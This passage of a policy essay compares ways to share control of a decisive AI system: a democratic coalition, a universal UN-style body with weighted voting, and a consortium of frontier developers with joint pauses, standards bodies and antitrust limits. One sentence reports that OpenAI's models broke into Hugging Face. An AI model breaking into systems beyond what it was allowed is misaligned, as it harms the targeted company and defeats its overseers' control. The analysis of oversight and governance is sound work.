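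The countries that turned down the fleet had their own weapons, while West Germany, which wanted it most, had none. The eight smaller founders in MacAskill's plan are closer to West Germany's position than to France's, because none of them is close to matching the leading American AI companies. They might therefore accept a minority share and an American veto, particularly if they expected the United States to go ahead without them. But West Germany's enthusiasm also alarmed Moscow, so giving an ally a share to reassure it can make an adversary feel less safe.

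In 1966 NATO settled for a Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy and plans, but the American president decides whether to use American weapons. France has never joined the group.

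## All states as members

MacAskill's allied project would have nine founders and leave the other 184 members of the United Nations with little or no say. A universal body would give all 193 a vote. Few of these states could build a decisive AI system and most could not deter others from using one, so the same voting rule would have to work for members with very unequal power.

### An assembly, a council and a secretariat

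Most universal organisations have three parts. An assembly of all the members usually meets once a year to set policy, approve the budget and elect a smaller council. The council meets more often and makes most decisions between assembly meetings. A secretariat of international staff prepares proposals and carries out the members' decisions. If such a body controlled a decisive AI system, the assembly would probably adopt and amend the model specification, the council would approve each use, and the secretariat would run the system. The staff would have no votes, but most members would lack their own AI experts and would depend on the staff to tell them what the system could do.

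The UN General Assembly passes ordinary resolutions by a simple majority and important ones by two thirds of the members voting. Forethought notes that the majority often outvotes powerful states, which foresaw this and ensured that resolutions would not bind them. They would lose that protection in a joint AI project, where a vote would take effect without their cooperation.

A large assembly can move fairly quickly when the question is simple. In February 2022, Russia vetoed the Security Council's resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly then met in emergency session and, six days after the invasion began, deplored it by 141 votes to 5. Russia ignored the vote. Detailed rules take far longer to agree, so a universal body would need to leave urgent decisions to its council.

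### Votes per state and votes per person

Giving every state one vote would give individuals very unequal voting weight. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants, the United States about 347 million and India about 1.46 billion, so a Tuvaluan would have about 35,000 times the voting weight of an American and 146,000 times that of an Indian. Forethought estimates that people in around 100 countries would have at least 100 times the voting weight of an American. Recent population estimates suggest the number is closer to 60 among UN members, but the inequality is still serious. The 97 least populous members make up a majority of the General Assembly and have around 280 million people between them, fewer than the United States.

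Votes in proportion to population would treat people equally but give India four times as many votes as the United States. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose suggested a compromise that makes each country's votes proportional to the square root of its population. He reasoned that citizens influence a world assembly only by swaying their own government. In a close national vote, the chance that one person decides the result falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so square-root weights give everyone about the same indirect influence. This works only if governments follow the majority of their citizens, which many do not.

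| Rule | Votes for Tuvalu | Votes for the US | Votes for India | Weight of one Tuvaluan, relative to one Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 146,000 |
| By population | 1 | 34,700 | 146,000 | 1 |
| By square root of population | 1 | 186 | 382 | 382 |

The Council of the European Union usually decides by a double majority, which requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Applied to the whole world, these thresholds would mean 107 states with about 5.3 billion people. Neither small states nor a few very populous ones could pass anything by themselves. China and India have almost exactly 35% of the world's people, so with one more partner they could block any proposal. The EU requires at least four states for a block based on population, so that its three largest members don't have a veto. The same rule would make China and India find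 two partners.

The double majority is the fairest of these rules, but it would be hard to persuade the United States to accept it. It is the country most likely to build the system, but with 4% of the world's people and one state out of 193, it could neither pass nor block a decision alone.

### Blocs and bought votes

Collusion in a universal body is mostly bloc voting and vote buying. Bloc voting became formal in 1964, when developing countries set up the UN Conference on Trade and Development as an alternative to the existing trade agreement. Its rules sorted members into political blocs and provided for conciliation before any vote. According to Forethought, members never used this procedure, because the blocs reached agreement informally. The Group of 77, which developing countries formed at that conference, now has more than 130 members, enough for a two-thirds majority in the General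 Assembly.

Blocs reduce the number of independent key holders, but small states have little influence unless they combine, so a bloc is not in itself an abuse. UN members belong to five regional groups, which they use to share out elected seats. If each group always voted as one, a two-thirds majority would need either the African and Asia-Pacific groups plus any other, or one of those two plus all three of the others. With the same one-in-ten probabilities as before, an abuse would pass with a probability of about 0.003, and a needed action would fail with a probability of about 0.06. Both probabilities would be practically zero if the 193 members decided independently. Regional groups often split on policy, so these figures describe an extreme case.

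Vote buying is hard to prove, but patterns of aid suggest that it happens. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rises by 59% on average while it holds an elected seat on the Security Council. The International Whaling Commission, which any state can join, shows how a supermajority rule can limit the effect of vote buying. In 2001 a Japanese fisheries official said that Japan, lacking military power, had to use diplomacy and promises of development aid to win support. The government denied buying votes. In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a symbolic vote by 33 to 32, but ending the ban on commercial whaling required three quarters of the votes. Japan never got that many and left in 2019.

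Control of a decisive AI system would be worth far more than whaling rights, so a buyer would have reason to spend more on votes. At $1 billion a year each, the 97 votes needed for a majority would cost $97 billion a year, roughly a tenth of American military spending. Norway and Singapore would not sell for $1 billion, but that is more than the annual output of several of the smallest members. A double majority is a good defence, because a buyer would also need the votes of states with most of the world's people. Secret ballots would make it harder to check that a bought state had voted as promised, but they would also hide a government's vote from its own citizens.

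### The International Atomic Energy Agency

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and their OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, as Klein and Patrick (2024) recount in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*.

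All of the IAEA's roughly 180 member states meet in a General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The outgoing Board gives 13 seats to the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, including the most advanced in regions that would otherwise be left out. The General Conference elects the other 22 members. The first group can change because membership depends on ability instead of a fixed date. India regularly holds one of these seats, though it is excluded from the groups that set membership by a fixed date.

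Each governor has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority is enough for most decisions, though the budget and the choice of Director General need two thirds. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 members abstaining. Russia and China voted against the finding but did not leave the agency.

Losing such votes does these powers little harm. The heaviest inspections fall on states without nuclear weapons, and the Board can do little to a violator except report it to the Security Council, where all five permanent members have vetoes. The case therefore shows that powerful states will join a universal body that mainly monitors other states.

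The International Atomic Energy Agency offers much less support for a universal body that controls the dangerous thing itself. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over part of their uranium to an international agency, which would have brought it closer to holding a key. They never gave it a significant stockpile. The closest it has come is a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which received its first delivery in 2019. The agency was also slow to become important. It began work in 1957 but, according to Forethought, did not take a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968. An AI body that took eleven years to become important would probably be too late.

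### The International Seabed Authority

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put the minerals of the deep seabed, outside any country's waters, under an International Seabed Authority. The Authority licenses mining and is meant to share the proceeds among states. Rich countries feared that a majority of developing states would outvote them under the original 1982 text, and most stayed out. A supplementary agreement in 1994 divided the Authority's 36-seat Council into chambers to reassure them.

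Four seats go to large consumers of seabed minerals, four to the largest investors in deep-sea mining, and four to major exporters of the same minerals from land. The other 24 go mostly to developing countries, some of them with special interests such as having no coast. Members first seek consensus. If they have to vote on a matter of substance, a proposal needs two thirds of the whole Council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three states in a four-seat chamber can therefore block a decision that the other 33 support. Decisions on sharing out the benefits require consensus.

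Suppose a 36-seat AI council copied this rule, with small chambers for leading AI developers, chip suppliers and major funders. In the probability model, if every member independently refuses a needed action one time in ten, the council fails to act about 1% of the time, compared with 41% for five states with vetoes. However, members of a chamber share an interest, so they are unlikely to decide independently. If each small chamber always votes as one, the failure rate rises to 27%.

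Germany, Japan, France, Britain, China and Russia all joined the Convention within about three years of the 1994 agreement, but the United States did not. Forethought's overview attributes this to a demand for weighted voting, but that can't be the whole explanation, because President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, which reserves a seat for the United States in the consumers' chamber. Joining requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to defeat it. Opponents disliked sharing royalties and putting American companies under an international authority.

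A rule that satisfies a president may therefore still be rejected at home. Chambers also protect groups of states rather than single states. If a chamber contained only the United States and China, a no vote from one of them would produce a tie, and the Authority's rule lets a proposal pass when a chamber ties. The United States could then block only proposals that China also opposed.

The United States, as an outsider, also kept its freedom to act. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Authority, meanwhile, has struggled to write mining rules. In 2021 Nauru, which has about 12,000 people and sponsors a subsidiary of a Canadian mining company, invoked a clause giving the Council two years to finish them. The Council missed the deadline. Nauru was using its rights as a member, but the company stood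 to gain the most. An AI firm might find a small state just as useful as a sponsor.

### The case for including everyone

The moral argument for giving every country a seat is the all-affected principle, that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that rich countries build most advanced AI, while its effects will fall disproportionately on poorer countries with weak institutions and labour-intensive economies. According to Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only a few states take an active and continuous part in the main international initiatives on AI. Universal membership would also come closest to meeting the standard of state consent, provided that states could refuse to join without being punished.

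The practical argument for including all states is that fewer would be left outside with a reason to build a rival system, and developers would have fewer places to put a data centre beyond the body's rules. But only a few countries could build a decisive system soon, so whether the United States and China join matters much more than the total number of members. Without those two, a body with 191 members would have great moral authority but would control almost nothing.

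Klein and Patrick, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubt that any single institution can govern AI. They expect several overlapping ones. Some would be open to all states, while others would admit only countries with shared aims or relevant abilities and might act faster. On this view, a universal body could gather evidence and spread benefits while a smaller group dealt with security. This would be a sensible way to regulate ordinary AI, but with a decisive system, the smaller group's members would hold the keys and everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

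### MacAskill's case against global democracy

MacAskill and Hadshar argue for a coalition of democracies over a global democracy, partly because they think it is more feasible. Global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for it might put Washington off any shared project. The United States might then go ahead alone, which they think could end in something like autocracy. They also want to avoid giving much formal power to authoritarian governments.

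The history of the seabed treaty supports them on feasibility. But universal membership doesn't require equal power over every decision. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1973, each country had one vote in an assembly, while a board with weighted votes ran the satellites. Changes to the treaty needed approval from two thirds of the states holding two thirds of the investment, or from 85% of the states whatever their investment. An AI project could similarly let all states vote on changes to the model specification and leave daily operations to a smaller group.

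Their second argument is that expanding from a coalition to the whole world would add little moral diversity. They value diversity because it makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful, and because compromise between different views is valuable. The earlier objection to counting by orders of magnitude applies here too. Also, the eight countries they consider most likely to take part (the nine founders of MacAskill's project without New Zealand) include none in Africa or Latin America and none with a Muslim or Hindu majority. The first African or Muslim-majority member could therefore add many new values, even if the billionth voter would add few.

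The third argument rests on the survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of a strong leader or military rule, compared with 31% in the eight likely members. This appears to be a 2023 survey that Pew Research Center describes in *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew asked about a strong leader who could make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts.

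Pew reports a median of 31% across the 24 countries, and the 64% figure does not appear in its analysis. Support for authoritarian rule ranged from 8% in Sweden to 77% in Indonesia and 85% in India. Forethought probably got 64% by weighting the countries by population. India has about two fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it would account for about 35 of the 64 points, and without it the average would be roughly 50%. By this survey, the typical country's opinions are no more authoritarian than the proposed coalition's. The figures are a stronger argument against voting by population than against universal membership, since India would have the same weight as Sweden under one state, one vote.

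The 64% is also weaker evidence of how people would vote than it seems. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, the share who proposed replacing it was highest in Greece, Israel and Spain, at just 1%. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world* reports World Values Survey data in which more than two fifths of respondents favoured a strong leader, while only about a tenth called democracy bad. Many people evidently like both. Support for undemocratic rule also exists within the coalition. VOA reports that 26% of Americans in the Pew survey supported a strong leader and 15% military rule.

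More direct evidence comes from Ghassim and Pauli's *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, a survey experiment with over 42,000 people in 17 countries. International majorities rejected a world government only when the question left its form unspecified and the analysis gave each country equal weight. In most countries, large majorities supported a democratic world government that would deal with global issues. But respondents were thinking of problems such as climate change, and might be warier of a world government with a decisive AI system.

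### What the United Nations has built

In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On 12 February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Two states abstained and 72 did not vote. The experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish annual assessments of existing research. Guterres said the panel would let all states take part on an equal footing, "regardless of their technological capacity" (AP, 2026). The panel would help the weaker members of a universal body judge proposals, but it has no power over any AI system.

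The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a week after the panel's preliminary report warned that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026), a UN release, promised every government an equal seat. It also described more than 1,500 written submissions, which give some idea of what a universal assembly would want. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most others ranked safety first. States without advanced AI might therefore use their votes mainly to demand access.

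The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative governance system, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Xinhua, 2026). American and Chinese representatives attended but were reluctant to make collective commitments, according to *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026). At another UN event that week, the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, called agreement among 193 members "almost impossible". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also describes a new UN commission of more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. The commission is meant to widen access to AI and has no regulatory powers.

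On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. Altman said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else (Legit.ng, *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence*, 2026). Britain and France wanted public control or an international framework, and China called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. The United States opposed a global regulatory body and wanted governments to develop their own expertise and share good practice (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The day before the briefing, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Reuters, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*).

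No UN body can use, stop or change a frontier AI system. The Security Council could in principle order a state to halt one, because its decisions can bind all members, but the United States and China could each veto the order. Amodei suggested much more modest steps, including narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). States could adopt that ban without sharing control of any AI system.

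## A consortium of frontier developers

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It did not need approval from the United Nations or China, because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already control them. Every other arrangement would have to take that control away from these companies. A developer consortium would leave control with the companies but require several of them to act jointly. They could merge, give each other vetoes, or create a body with the power to halt any of them.

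### A merged project

In a merged project, the companies would put their researchers, chips and model weights into one new company. Its board would hold the keys, and the former owners would elect the board, probably with votes in proportion to what each had contributed. Anthropic's valuation reached about $800 billion in April 2026, on par with OpenAI's (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). If only those two merged on these terms, neither would have a majority, and either could block the other.

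Under company law, a founding company could sell its shares but could not take the joint system with it. Its researchers could still leave and take what they know. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI shortly before they started the company in 2021.

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case. Felstead (2026), a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter gives no measurable criteria for either "value-aligned" or "close". Several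 companies might also meet the condition at once if they are only a few months apart, as Amodei says they are, and the charter has no rule for choosing which to assist.

The promise to step aside remains in OpenAI's charter. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that requires the new company to publish the charter, a much weaker duty than carrying it out. In April 2026 OpenAI released a new statement of principles that leaves out the promise. Desmarais reports that OpenAI now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

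The next day another commitment that depended on AGI appeared to end. For years, a clause had provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces how the clause's wording changed. Promising to give way, or to give up revenue, is fairly easy while AGI is remote. A consortium that relied on such a promise would need to settle its terms, including what triggers it, long before anyone was close to triggering it.

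### Separate companies with vetoes over each other

OpenAI's leaders suggested a looser arrangement in May 2023. The leading developers could either join a government-run project or agree among themselves to limit the growth of AI capability, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. Under the second option, the companies would stay separate but could sign a binding contract that gives each a veto over the steps they fear most, such as a training run above a certain size or the use of a new model to build its successor.

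OpenAI and Microsoft tried a narrow version of this. In 2023 OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve any model above a certain capability level before either company deployed it. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. The board had no authority over what either company trained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval, which Microsoft at first disputed. Direct rivals would have more reason to cheat than these two companies, which were partners and would both profit from GPT-4.

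With four members, each dangerous step would need the consent of three rivals. If each rival refuses one time in ten, they block 27% of steps. If each refuses four times in ten because it is behind and wants time to catch up, they block 78%. The agreement is meant to block dangerous steps, but vetoes made for commercial reasons will not depend much on how dangerous a step is. The leading company would lose the most from such vetoes and so would have the least reason to sign. Members could also trade approvals for each other's risky runs, and outsiders would have no vote against them.

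*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) describes a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, that relies on test results instead of rivals' judgement. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause work on it and notify the others, which would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once researchers had investigated and reduced the danger and the model met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The auditor then holds the key, and no company can use a veto just to catch up.

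A company that left either arrangement would keep its weights, staff and chips. The contract could require long notice or a large payment, but a lawsuit over the breach would probably last longer than the few months that separate the leading companies. The remaining members would then have to choose between falling behind and dropping their own restraints, so one departure could end the agreement.

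### A standards body that can halt its members

A standards body would make these decisions instead of the companies. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine, suspend or expel them. Public representatives outnumber industry ones on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA's power comes mainly from federal law, which requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so a broker that quits or loses its membership loses its business.

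Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026, with backing from the US government. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called for industry coordination that month.

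Google, OpenAI and Anthropic provisionally named their proposed body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be its chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). SAFA would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks. It would also set criteria for outside testers and common rules for reporting serious incidents, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*. The founders had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, and the reported plans do not include a power to halt a member.

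Without a law like the one behind FINRA, a company could leave SAFA and lose only its endorsement. Meta never joined. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products. To halt an unwilling member, the body would need to control something the member could not do without. It could hold part of the code that decrypts each member's weights, as the founding states would in MacAskill's design. Or chip makers and cloud providers could agree to serve only members in good standing, but this might be an illegal boycott.

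The body's voting rules would also matter. If the three founders appointed its board and decided by majority, any two could halt the third, and all three could write rules that newcomers could not afford to meet. Giving public representatives a majority of the seats, as FINRA does, would reduce these risks if someone other than the companies chose them.

### How far companies cooperated in 2026

So far, the companies have cooperated mainly by talking, testing and sharing information. Their oldest forum is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. It funds safety research and has an information-sharing agreement, but according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), very few details of how the sharing works are public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested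 each other's models, though only ones they had already released.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could find security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from the public and, in spring 2026, started Project Glasswing, which gave access to more than 40 companies that maintain critical infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and fix the flaws. The partners benefited from the model and shared what they learned, but Anthropic alone controlled it and could decide who used it.

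On 28 July, employees of several rival companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause later.

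Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was correct. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

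The first step was the easiest to agree on because each company could take it without the others. On 16 November OpenAI began outside assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols for these assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Embedded assessors can warn the public that a company is about to do something dangerous, but the company still decides whether to do it.

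The White House accord of 29 September committed its signatories to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Each company answers for its own conduct, and none gained a vote over another. In November ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go badly wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pledges.

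On 30 November the leading companies again asked for limits. In a sequel to his essay, Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. OpenAI asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Its plan is therefore closest to the second design, although no company would have a veto over another.

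### What developers could offer

The companies know their systems better than anyone who might replace them. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates frontier models, but people in the industry doubt that it has the expertise or money to examine the most complex ones. The industry has an interest in believing this, but governments probably would have to rely on the companies' engineers for years. Even if a group of states held the formal keys, they might still depend on developers to explain what each decision would do.

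Developers can also act quickly. Altman and Musk answered Amodei's September essay on the day he published it, while Congress had passed no law on the subject eleven weeks later. A single company can stop work as soon as it decides to. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to Ya Libnan. Agreement between companies has been much slower, and the same executives were still proposing common limits at the end of November.

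The strongest practical argument for a consortium is that no one would have to hand over a working system. A great-power club or a world body would have to persuade or force the companies to surrender their weights, and spies might steal them during the transfer. A consortium could start with the models, staff and data centres its members already have. This makes it an attractive interim arrangement, especially if the members agree in advance to pass their keys to a public body.

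### No mandate and a motive to keep racing

Nobody elected the companies, and their leaders have said that the companies should not decide alone. In September OpenAI wrote that the decision to pursue fully self-improving AI must depend on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A consortium would replace one company with four or five, which gives some protection against a single ruler but gives the public no say. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the limits of AI systems, but admitted that they did not know how to design a process for this.

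Commercial motives make the problem worse. Anthropic plans to wait only 14 days, while Amodei suggests 60 to 90 for everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much caution a company will give up while its rivals remain free to race. OpenAI likewise cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A binding consortium would reduce that disadvantage among its members, but not the pressure from companies that stayed outside.

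Critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy of racing while setting a good example encourages others to race too, and that its standards are still badly inadequate. Defenders can reply that Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed valuable products for safety, but the companies chose those delays and could end them without anyone's permission.

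### Boards that others can overrule

A company's vote in a consortium would be only as reliable as the people who control the company. OpenAI's first design put a nonprofit board with no duty to investors in control. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do so, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had no seat on the board.

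Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that depended on the company's survival. According to press reports, the directors also asked Amodei to lead OpenAI and proposed merging it with Anthropic, but he declined. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him stayed on the new board. A law firm reviewed his conduct and concluded in March 2024 that it had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

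One lesson is that a board can have formal authority it cannot use. Employees, investors and a partner with spare computing power held the real veto, because they could move the company's most valuable assets elsewhere in a week. A consortium would face the same problem in each member company, and a vote of three companies out of four might in practice be a vote of three chief executives. A kinder reading is that the directors explained themselves so poorly that the staff had little reason to trust them, and that better preparation might have produced a different result.

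OpenAI's structure has changed since then. The foundation that controls the company owns about a quarter of its shares and can appoint and remove its directors. Only two of the foundation's eleven directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a director under the agreement with California. If the foundation's board decides by simple majority, any action against the company's management would need the support of at least four directors who also sit on the company's board. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders, but its board decides how to weigh them, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

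The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, has trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares, and Anthropic introduced their power over the board in stages. The trustees can only choose directors, who then have to persuade or replace the chief executive. The trustees do not approve training runs or releases.

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision remains, the seven founders could not use it with only their 50.1% of general shareholder votes, but they might if enough large investors joined them. The trust has never faced a crisis like OpenAI's. Even if it survived a legal challenge, it could lose its power in practice if most employees followed a dismissed chief executive to a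 rival with chips ready for them.

### Why a joint pause could be illegal

Companies that agreed to restrain themselves could also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se" and hear no justification for them. The government can prosecute these as crimes, and individuals can go to prison. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

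A joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and an agreement to limit output is a classic per se offence. Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on the design. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. An arrangement with a common auditor falls in between, because a failed test at one company would still restrict the output of another. The features that would make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

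Safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient toward AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on the question, and might well tell it not to sign.

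The first case began on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is the public exchange of 12 September, and they also cite the July letter. Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, since the companies set no common limit or date. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. On 16 November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, but did not decide whether there was an agreement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

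A merged project could pause without violating Section 1, because a single company cannot conspire with itself. But the merger would have to comply with the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of the three or four leading developers would be an obvious target. If the government approved it, the most concentrated design would be freer under antitrust law to pause than separate companies bound by a loose agreement.

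### Exemptions and the risk of a cartel

Felstead suggests several ways to make narrow cooperation legal. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge joint research by the rule of reason and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, but an amendment could allow those that respond to a specific danger, expire after a set time, and remain open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 cybersecurity law that lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability, but that would cover only warnings, not pauses.

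Regulators could act sooner than legislators. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they began consulting on new ones. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a proposed agreement. Neither new guidelines nor a letter would protect a company completely, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead prefers a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at certain thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and the law would also bind those that refused to join a consortium.

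The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions, while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their plans may explain the difference, because companies can appoint their own auditors without an exemption but can't safely agree on a common speed without one. The administration may not want to help them agree on a speed. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

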